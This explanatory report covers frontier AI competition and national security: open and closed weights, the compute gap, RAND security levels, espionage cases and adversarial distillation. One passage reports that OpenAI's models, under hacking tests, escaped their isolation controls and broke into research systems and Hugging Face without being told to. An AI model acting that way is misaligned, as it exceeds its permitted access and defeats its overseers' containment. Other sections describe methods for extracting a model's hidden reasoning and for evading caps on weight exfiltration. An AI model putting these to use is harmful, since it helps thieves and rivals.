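# National security and competition between frontier AI developers

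## Who builds frontier AI, and why does it matter that they compete?

A frontier AI developer is a company or institute that builds artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable available. As of December 2026, there are about a dozen, nearly all in the United States and China. They compete for customers, engineers, chips and investors. Their competition matters for national security because a general-purpose model that can write and repair software can also help its user break into other people's software, and because the US and Chinese governments both regard a lead in AI as a form of national power.

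Competition between frontier AI developers can damage national security in three ways. Secrets and capabilities leak from one developer to another, developers in a hurry spend less on safety, and the least guarded capable model limits what everyone else's precautions can achieve. How each works depends on what a developer has to lose, sell or give away.

### Weights, access and safeguards

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does well on its training data. Anyone with a copy of the file can run and alter the model.

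The strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on its own computers or a cloud provider's. Customers use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Because the weights stay on those computers, the developer can screen requests, close an abuser's account, correct the model quickly or withdraw it.

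A developer that releases a model's weights gives up that control, because anyone can download the file and nobody can recall it. Users have good reasons to want open weights. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article from the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, points out that a business gets a strong base model without paying to train one, and can keep sensitive data on its own servers. The hardware can be modest. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model of 816 billion parameters that runs on two Apple desktop computers.

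"Open weights" is a narrower term than "open source". Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, examined sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can use and change such a model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch.

They usually change it by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples so that the weights shift towards a new task. BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, built its factory model this way from domestic open models, adding its own manufacturing expertise and production-line data. Fine-tuning can also undo a developer's safeguards, meaning its measures against misuse or loss of control. Some safeguards are in the weights, as when a developer trains a model to refuse requests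 for help with a nerve agent. Others are outside the model, such as filters that read requests and answers, identity checks on customers, and limits on who gets access at all. When a developer publishes the weights, only the trained refusals are included. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that anyone with enough technical skill can remove them. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason and reports strong results, though its announcement gives no figures for copies that somebody has fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

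### The developers

Five American companies matter most. Anthropic (whose models are called Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) keep their strongest models closed, though OpenAI and Google have published weights for smaller ones. xAI keeps its current Grok models closed and has opened only older versions, according to *头部厂商密集更新开源模型，押注下一场AI角力赛道* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, but *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company wants to keep a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

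In China the main developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (GLM), formerly Zhipu. All six publish model weights, and lately these have included the weights of their best models. In August 2026, 吕 reported, Alibaba released the weights of a model from its top "Max" tier for the first time. Moonshot followed in November with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily Online calls the largest open model in the world. DeepSeek's licence terms are among the loosest. Its V4.1 Flash carries the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, remark that other developers' licences are growing more restrictive.

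Europe's main developer is Mistral AI, in Paris, which publishes the weights of many of its models.

Any such list goes out of date quickly and depends on who draws it up. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), also written for CNAS, counts seven leading Chinese developers, adding Baidu and Tencent and leaving out StepFun. In October 2026, the highest-ranked open model on one widely used index came from Xiaomi, a company better known for its phones.

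American companies with closed models lead, and Chinese companies with open ones follow some months behind. This broad pattern is steadier than the individual rankings. On 1 September 2026, according to Mozilla's account of the same index, the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four were open. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, attributes the difference to national strengths. It says American developers have more computing power and use it to stay ahead, while Chinese developers spread their models through permissive licences and low prices, and improve them faster because so many people build on them. The Chinese approach seems to be working. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, says Chinese models made up 41 percent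 of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, a New York company that runs a main site for sharing models.

### The gap in computing power

Training a frontier model and running it for millions of users both take very large numbers of specialised chips. The clearest recent measure of the gap between US and Chinese holdings comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

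Huawei does not publish what is inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and identified the cooling units. From the units' type, size and number, they calculated how much heat each building could shed and therefore how much electricity its computers could draw. Moving fan blades and a plume of water vapour showed which buildings were running. They then inferred from Huawei's chip sales over time that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the weaker 910B. A 910C does roughly three quarters of the work of Nvidia's H100, the usual benchmark, so the campus has about 81,000 "H100-equivalents", compared with about 14 times as many at Colossus 2.

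The 90 percent interval for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of it would leave the campus at about an eighth of Colossus 2. Horinger also appears to be among the largest Chinese sites, since the search found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the group's running record of the site, projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there in early 2028.

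Comparing national totals, Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution at Stanford, puts America ahead by roughly seven to one and thinks the gap is widening. Most of the gap comes from chips. US export controls keep the best Nvidia products from Chinese buyers, and Beijing presses its companies to buy domestic ones. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and put Huawei's output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Spending also matters, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. China has the advantage in new electricity supply. By Wang's figures, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating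 capacity since 2020, while the United States has added about 200.

A developer this short of chips cannot win by using more computing power than its rivals. It can design models that need less of it, which Chinese engineers have done with some success. It can publish its models' weights and let other people supply the machines to run them. It can also train its models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, which Wang credits with helping Chinese developers stay close behind.

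### How competition becomes a security problem

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, build frontier models. Alder's newest model turns out to be very good at finding unknown flaws in the software hospitals run on. Alder keeps the weights closed, offers the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, and schedules four months of tests before a wider release.

Birch wants the same skill but lacks the chips to develop it alone. It slips several hundred accounts past Alder's checks, collects answers from Alder's model and trains its own model on them. It could also hire an engineer who remembers how Alder did it, or pay someone to steal the weights. Through this leakage, Birch gets much of the capability at a fraction of the cost, but none of Alder's filters or identity checks, because the answers don't contain them.

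Alder's managers then hear that Birch is about to launch. Every month of testing now means lost customers, so they cut the four months to one, and the shortened tests miss a simple way to get the model to answer requests it should refuse. If the flaw leads to an attack, hospitals and patients will suffer most of the harm, and little of it will cost Alder money. Birch's managers are making the same calculation. Neither company can escape the pressure to cut testing by being careful on its own, because the other would launch first.

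Finally, Birch publishes its weights to win over software developers. A criminal gang downloads them, fine-tunes the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and looks for hospitals to attack. By this time Alder may have repaired its model and installed the best filters in the industry. This doesn't stop the gang, which never sends Alder a request, because safeguards differ between developers and attackers can choose a model with weaker ones.

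Something close to the first step of this story happened in April 2026, when, according to CNAS, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws and withheld the model from public release. Withholding a model like this gives defenders time to fix the flaws. How much time they have depends on when somebody else reaches the same capability and what they do with it.

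The example also applies if Alder and Birch are in the same country. Information can leak between two companies in San Francisco, and each can pressure the other to rush. Both problems are worse across a border, because contracts and court rulings are harder to enforce there and the thief may be an intelligence service.

Competition may not always push developers towards less safety. CNAS argues that business and government customers tend to be cautious, which gives developers who want to sell to them a commercial reason to be careful. The incentive is weaker with consumers, who can hardly judge how safe a model is, and weakest for models used only inside the company, which have no customers. Meta says publishing model weights helps safety work advance across the field. Outside researchers can study a downloaded model in ways no API permits, but so can anyone else who downloads it, including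 criminal gangs.

### Whose security?

CNAS distinguishes three US interests: limiting misuse of AI, keeping AI systems reliable and under control, and staying ahead of rivals, especially China. These interests conflict because hurrying to stay ahead makes the first two a lower priority, while stopping until those problems are solved could weaken the country's position.

Remler details fears that Chinese models could strengthen China's armed forces and hackers, serve censorship and espionage, and make other economies dependent on Chinese technology. Remler treats Chinese companies as potential instruments of the state, citing a 2017 law that obliges every organisation to assist national intelligence work. Remler also challenges much of the talk of a race, arguing that an AI system able to run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States even if American systems are better.

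One reason to hurry is that a lead in AI might change the balance of military power. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. The next decade would then bring a century's worth of progress. Missile submarines deter attack because they are hard to find, and that much progress might make them easy to find. A government that thinks this possible will not want a rival to get there first. The OpenAI team offer the scenario as an illustration, and none of the security experts they interviewed felt able to predict what will happen. Anthropic goes further in a policy paper of May 2026, urging Washington to lock in a lead by tightening controls on chips and blocking distillation. Both companies have a stake in this argument, because governments that see AI as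 strategic are good customers, and the measures Anthropic recommends would hold back its competitors.

Beijing describes its position very differently. A Xinhua report on Guangming Online presents open Chinese models as a way to close an "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, quoted by People's Daily Online, says inclusive AI has to be built on open-source foundations. These official outlets are promoting national champions and say little about misuse.

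China's fears are easier to find in documents that Remler cites. Xi Jinping has called technology "the main arena of international competition" and treats technological self-reliance as a condition of security. In 2023 Chinese military commentators warned that Western models, trained on data full of Western political values, could subtly influence their users. The government's 2025 framework for AI safety lists "supply chain safety" and "challenges to existing social order" among the risks. Remler takes these as signs of a drive for political control, which is hard to dispute for the last item. But foreign governments have already cut China off from the best chips, which is enough to explain its worry about supply chains. Beijing sees fast development at home as the way out of that dependence. Brookings adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well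 as defence. Progress by either government gives the other a reason to speed up.

Chatham House, the London think tank, finds that states without a frontier developer are increasingly afraid of relying on either power for such an important technology, in a world they see as more hostile and transactional. The growing closeness between AI companies and armed forces, most visible in the United States, adds to the worry. Many governments are therefore trying to build their own AI industries, even where that costs more or means using less mature technology. A Swiss public consortium has trained a national model and released everything, including the training data. Singapore took a shorter route by building a model for Southeast Asian languages on top of Alibaba's Qwen.

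Singapore's choice shows why these states may see an open-weight release differently than Washington does. Remler counts a foreign system built on Chinese weights as a dependency that may have Chinese ideology and security holes built in. The government that downloaded the weights may see them more as insurance, because its copy keeps working whatever Washington or Beijing decides. But having the copy doesn't entitle the government to the next version, and anyone who wants to attack its hospitals can download the same file.

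## What can spies take from a frontier developer, and how well is it guarded?

Developers that publish their model weights still have training methods, hardware designs and plans they want to keep secret. Developers of closed models also have to guard their weights. Which of these secrets a thief wants most depends on what the thief lacks, and some become outdated much faster than others.

### What a thief gains

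Stolen weights work immediately and outside the developer's supervision, according to *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), a report from the Israeli news site ynet. The hardware to run them on a small scale isn't hard to find. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up one terabyte. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so two servers with eight chips each can hold the model with room to spare. That would be enough for an intelligence service looking for flaws in foreign software, but a company selling the model to millions of people would need thousands of chips.

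The advantage from stealing a model's weights shrinks as the field advances. A thief eight months behind the leader gains roughly eight months on the day of the theft, but starts to fall behind again when the leader finishes its next model, because the weights are the result of training and don't show how it was done. The thief can still use the stolen model to train its own, without the account limits that hinder distillation through an API. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, it may remain dangerous long after better models appear, because hospitals and water companies are slow to install patches.

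A stolen training method is most useful to a thief who builds models. Suppose a developer discovers how to reach a given level of performance with a third of the computing power. A rival that steals the method can train each later model as though it had three times as many chips. For Chinese developers, whose main shortage is chips, this could matter more than any single set of weights. The gain lasts until somebody publishes the method or the rival would have found it anyway.

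Methods are also very hard to guard. The important part, such as the right mixture of data or a setting that stops a long training run from collapsing, may fit in a single sentence that an engineer can remember and repeat at a new job. California, where most American developers are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

Stolen designs for chips and data centres take a long time to become useful. Whoever steals them still has to find a factory that can make the chips, and US export controls keep Chinese companies from using the best factories. But knowing how to make thousands of chips work together on one model stays useful through several generations of hardware.

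Unreleased models may be the most dangerous thing to lose. They can be much more capable than any model on sale, and a developer may have held one back because of what it can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A thief would get the capability before defenders had used it to fix security flaws.

Unpublished research can be just as sensitive. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that could weaken some of the encryption now in use, though ynet notes that American officials saw no immediate or widespread threat. A government that stole such a discovery could try it on messages it intercepted years ago and kept in the hope of reading them. Adopting stronger encryption now would not protect those messages, so the discovery would remain useful for as long as the old secrets mattered.

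### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for rating a developer's defences comes from RAND, a nonprofit American research institute that does much of its work for the US government. RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights groups attackers into classes, based on who might try to steal the weights and how much effort they would put in, and sets out defences to match. A developer is at security level 3 (SL3) if it could probably stop attackers in the third class and all weaker ones.

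| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
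| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | A thousand experts, years, up to $1 billion |

The step from SL3 to SL4 is bigger than the budgets suggest, because a state's hackers needn't fear arrest at home and their government may be able to tap the cables that carry the developer's traffic. RAND's researchers thought that no developer could reach SL5 with the technology of 2024, and that reaching it would take help from national security agencies.

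"Securing AI Model Weights", a 2024 RAND report, lists 38 distinct ways to get at a model's weights. An attacker can exploit a software flaw to run code on the developer's machines, log in with a stolen password, or attack the system that decides who may log in. Attackers can also tamper with equipment or software before the developer buys it. Spies can enter the building, bribe or blackmail an employee, or plant one of their own. A few routes are specific to AI, such as hiding malicious code in a model file that researchers download and open. Any one route is enough, so a developer with superb network security is still vulnerable if it recruits carelessly.

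### Nine days for a terabyte

The size of the weights gives defenders one advantage. Moving a terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, which is not unusual in a data centre, but a little over nine days at 10 megabits per second. A developer that caps outgoing traffic from the machines holding its weights can therefore stretch a theft from minutes to more than a week, which gives staff time to respond to an alarm.

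The cap on outgoing data is easier to set on some machines than on others. Suppose a popular service sends out a billion answers a day at two kilobytes each, or two terabytes in total. That is enough legitimate traffic to hide two copies of the model, so the developer has to limit each group of machines separately and check that the outgoing data consists of answers. An unreleased model with a few hundred users inside the company needs far less traffic, so a tight cap would barely disrupt their work.

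Thieves have ways around the cap. They can compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality, which cuts the nine days to less than five. Somebody who can get into the building and plug in a drive doesn't need the network. The cap also doesn't protect a training method, because it might be short enough to fit in a text message.

### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the newspaper learned of the rating from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well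 short of what it takes to stop a country like China. Reuters could not independently confirm the story, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The closest OpenAI came to answering was an earlier statement, given to the same newspaper in November, that it treats protecting its technology, data and people as a matter of national importance.

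Anthropic's objection is partly fair, because outside reviewers can miss defences that a company keeps quiet about, though they can miss weaknesses just as easily. But Faisal writes that Anthropic had already conceded, in a risk report published in August, that its security wasn't good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. The company treated sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with states that string together zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about). It added that no other frontier developer could stop these attackers either. A company that sells to banks and governments has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, so the admission is better evidence than the anonymous rating. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how companies protect the models they use internally, also places frontier developers at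 roughly SL3.

Whether a developer is at SL3 or slightly below hardly affects whether China could steal its weights, because defences against states start at SL4. It does affect the risk from insiders, because a developer at SL3 should be able to stop an ordinary disloyal employee, while one just below that level can't count on doing so.

The companies started with very little security. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, recalls in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that its security team in 2022 consisted of two part-time employees. Two years later Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, talked to insiders at the leading American developers, and The Washington Times (2024) described security at some of them as "pitiful". Defences have improved a good deal since then, but the models have also become far more valuable to steal. Anne Neuberger,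 a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that the government should make them do it.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented theft from a frontier developer was committed by an employee, without hacking. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he took more than two thousand pages of confidential documents from Google's network and put them in a personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He copied the material into Apple's Notes app and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him get past Google's checks.

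Ding took documents explaining how Google builds the supercomputers that train its models, but no model weights. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), the software through which chips communicate, the system that coordinates thousands of them on one job, and a custom network card. Prosecutors counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), and argued that they would let Ding skip large parts of the design process.

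Around June 2022, Ding was also discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was running his own start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technologies. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and that only ten people in the world could do it. Late that year he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, writing that he would help China match the international level of computing infrastructure. While he was in China, a former intern scanned Ding's badge at Google's offices to make it look as if he were at work.

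Google caught Ding because it heard in late 2023 that he had presented his start-up to investors at a public event in China, not because of an alarm on its network. It then locked him out, more than half a year after the last of the uploads. Ding had also lied to an investigator about whether he had Google documents on his own computer. He had downloaded the files to that computer less than two weeks before resigning.

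The FBI arrested Ding in March 2024, and the US Department of Justice at first charged him only with stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors added economic espionage counts in February 2025. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, a jury took three hours to find him guilty on all fourteen counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

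Ding's lawyers mainly argued two things. They said the jury could only guess at his plans, because he never used, sold or passed on the documents. They also said Google had hardly treated the documents as secrets, since more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them and the company labelled confidential material inconsistently. The jury rejected both arguments, but the second still reflects badly on Google's security. When so many people can open a file, a spy needs only one of them, and an unusual reader is hard to notice.

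Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10. On 1 September 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day. Ding also received two years of supervised release and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. That penalty may not deter an engineer who could gain a founder's stake in an AI company.

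### Other thefts, leaks and intrusions

Nobody has publicly shown that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, but such a theft could stay hidden. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a victim who does notice may not disclose it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, and the breach became public only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The hacker apparently didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models.

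Weights have leaked in other ways. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had supplied for early use. Neither model was the most capable of its day, and both leaked through people who had permission to use them.

States have also broken into companies that frontier developers rely on. Microsoft, then OpenAI's main cloud provider, disclosed in January 2024 that hackers working for Russian intelligence had been reading its executives' email. Two months later it said they had also reached some of its source code. They got in by guessing the password of an old test account. Attackers capable of SL5 operations will still use SL1 methods when those are enough.

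In the most talked-about case of 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). According to Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026), a digest of court papers and press reports, investigators say that Alfozan plugged a recorder into the back of a television in an executive conference room and hid it with toilet paper. They also say that OpenAI's guards found a second recorder in a bag containing his wallet, and that somebody had used a chatbot account linked to his spouse to ask about installing and disguising such a device.

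It isn't clear whom the recordings were for. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family kept in frequent contact with Alfozan and tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They told the court that he might have been acting for a foreign government, his own business, or both. According to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), the complaint doesn't allege spying. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that agents arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia. The one-way ticket may be less suspicious than it sounds, because his lawyers found that 96 of his 138 bookings since January 2021 were one-way.

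A judge first ordered Alfozan held without bail, but by late November he was out on bond. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) quotes his lawyer as looking forward to defending the case. *Espionage Comes For AI* (Bhutia, 2026) called the affair possibly the first confirmed case of spying inside an AI firm. That was premature, since no court has confirmed the allegations, and the Ding verdict came nine months earlier.

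American developers also accuse one another of stealing secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI was hiring xAI's employees to obtain xAI's source code and methods of running data centres. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint, finding that it described what departing employees had done but no misconduct by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to try again. Such disputes are hard to judge from outside because a company may hire a rival's engineer but may not use the rival's secrets, and the engineer's general expertise is hard to separate from the secrets they remember.

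Since then, AI models have become able to help with break-ins. In September 2026, a participant in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). This was a friendly test, but spies can use models in the same way, and some attacks that RAND estimated in 2024 would take ten experts may now take fewer.

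OpenAI has also had an intrusion by its own models. While it was testing how well they could hack, with their safeguards deliberately reduced, they got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI writes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A model with those skills and access to the developer's network is an insider in RAND's sense, but background checks can't screen it.

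### The price of tighter security

Developers are tightening security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and screens off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. It told investors in its stock market listing documents that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities".

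Further security measures would be more disruptive. Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and limit what employees can see. Mehta (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that this could slow the development of new models. For example, a researcher might have to wait for permission to try an idea on the newest model, an engineer might be unable to take an error log home, and two teams might make the same mistake because neither may read the other's notes.

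As with safety testing, the developer suffers the delay while others get much of the benefit. This is a strong argument for a common rule, and OpenAI has asked governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems. Such a rule would also suit OpenAI, because its competitors would face the same costs and smaller ones would find them harder to bear. Rosen wants the government to help too, by sharing classified threat assessments and providing support from its own specialists.

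Security measures can also harm foreign-born staff. Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi, but a security department that treated foreign origin as grounds for suspicion would have to suspect a large part of its own workforce. The American think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degrees in China, slightly more than had taken them in the United States. The US Justice Department ran its China Initiative against economic espionage from 2018 to 2022, and dropped it after conceding that it had created a harmful perception of bias against people with ties to China. Suspicion can also defeat its own purpose, because a researcher who feels unwelcome and moves back to Beijing can legally take years of experience along.

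Nationality is a poor guide to who might spy. People of any nationality can be bribed or blackmailed, and restricting what each employee can open or copy works against all of them. If Google had let a few hundred people read its chip designs instead of 160,000, Ding would have found it harder to steal them.

### How China guards its own

Chinese developers publish their model weights, but the government and at least one company have reportedly restricted travel by people who work on AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive and use the case in negotiations, as they believe it did when Canada arrested Huawei's Meng Wanzhou at American request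 in 2018. A few weeks later, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. According to the Financial Times, Beijing barred two founders of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, from leaving the country in March 2026 while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

The fear of American spying has a basis. In 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, citing documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers and looked for ways to exploit its equipment. American officials replied that they spy for national security and don't pass foreign companies' secrets to American ones. Chinese officials see little difference. China also has more to lose than the published weights suggest, because DeepSeek's engineers know how they trained their model with so few chips, and the model file doesn't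 show that.

Travel bans are much less targeted than entry controls such as turnstiles. They keep researchers from attending conferences and learning what others are doing, and may persuade ambitious students in California not to return home. They also make it harder for Chinese and American safety researchers to meet.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Outside evaluators need access that security departments want to restrict. A government institute or an independent team that tests a new model for dangerous abilities may need to use it before release, without some of its safeguards, and sometimes with a view of its inner workings. Each such arrangement gives spies another way in, and an evaluator with ten employees and ordinary laptops may well be the easiest route to a model whose developer has spent millions on defence. Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert studied the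 problem for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes risks ranging from leaked intellectual property to tampering with the model and exploitation by state-sponsored hackers. Hurel says these risks "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised".

Secrecy can also protect a company from criticism. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 for an alleged leak. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had earlier sent the board a memo calling the company's protection against foreign spies badly inadequate, and that the alleged leak was a document about safety planning he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said that his warnings about security had not led to his dismissal, and disputed other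 parts of his account. In October 2026 the company dismissed more people over alleged leaks. Outsiders find it very hard to tell whether an employee gave away a training method or revealed a safety problem, and employees who want to report such a problem may decide not to risk being dismissed.

The dispute over the December reviews centres on the same difficulty. Anthropic says that RAND's reviewers didn't see its internal systems, so their rating may be wrong, but customers and legislators have no better rating to go by. Letting reviewers in would settle more than another statement from either side. They could work on the developer's premises and machines, and leave without copying anything. But the developer would decide what they saw, unless they were sent by a government with the power to insist on more.

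## How do rivals copy a model through ordinary access?

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a rival learn a great deal from a closed model through ordinary accounts. Engineers call the model that gives the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. Developers routinely use distillation, mostly to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It is called adversarial distillation when a company uses it on another developer's model against that developer's wishes and terms.

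### From prompts to training

Suppose Birch, the company short of chips in the earlier example, wants its model to get better at repairing software. It first collects bug reports from public software projects to use as prompts, keeping the ones its own model can't fix, because a model learns little from problems it already solves. It can also ask Alder's model to invent more problems of the same kind.

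Next, Birch collects answers. The reasoning behind a repair is often more useful than the repair itself, because the student can learn from it how to find the next one. Many American developers hide their models' full reasoning to prevent this kind of copying, and distillers try to extract it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one method is to ask the model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

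Birch then filters what it has collected. It runs each repair against the software's own tests and throws out the failures and duplicates. Essays and business plans have no such tests, so Birch can ask Alder's model to grade them.

Finally, Birch trains its model, the student, to predict the teacher's answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher used. The penalty is 2.3 when that probability is 10 percent, 0.7 when it is 50 percent, and zero when it is 100 percent. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total penalty, so the student gradually learns to write what the teacher would have written.

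Distillation used to require more than ordinary access. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), an article for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that the student model traditionally learned from the teacher model's probabilities for all the possible next tokens. These probabilities carry much more information than the single token the teacher outputs, but customers of a closed model usually see only the text.

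A distiller can also use a rival's model as the grader in reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems itself and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A simple program can check a sum, but as CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out, it takes a strong model to judge whether another model has correctly rewritten a large piece of software in a different programming language.

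### What the student learns

Distillation works best for skills that show up in text and are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 by fine-tuning a mid-sized Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own reasoning model, R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a hard American mathematics competition. The same Qwen model solved only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples.

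Anthropic has measured how much a model's hidden reasoning helps a distiller, as reported in 许 (2026), *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent. The comparison measures the benefit of full reasoning over summaries, not the total benefit of distillation.

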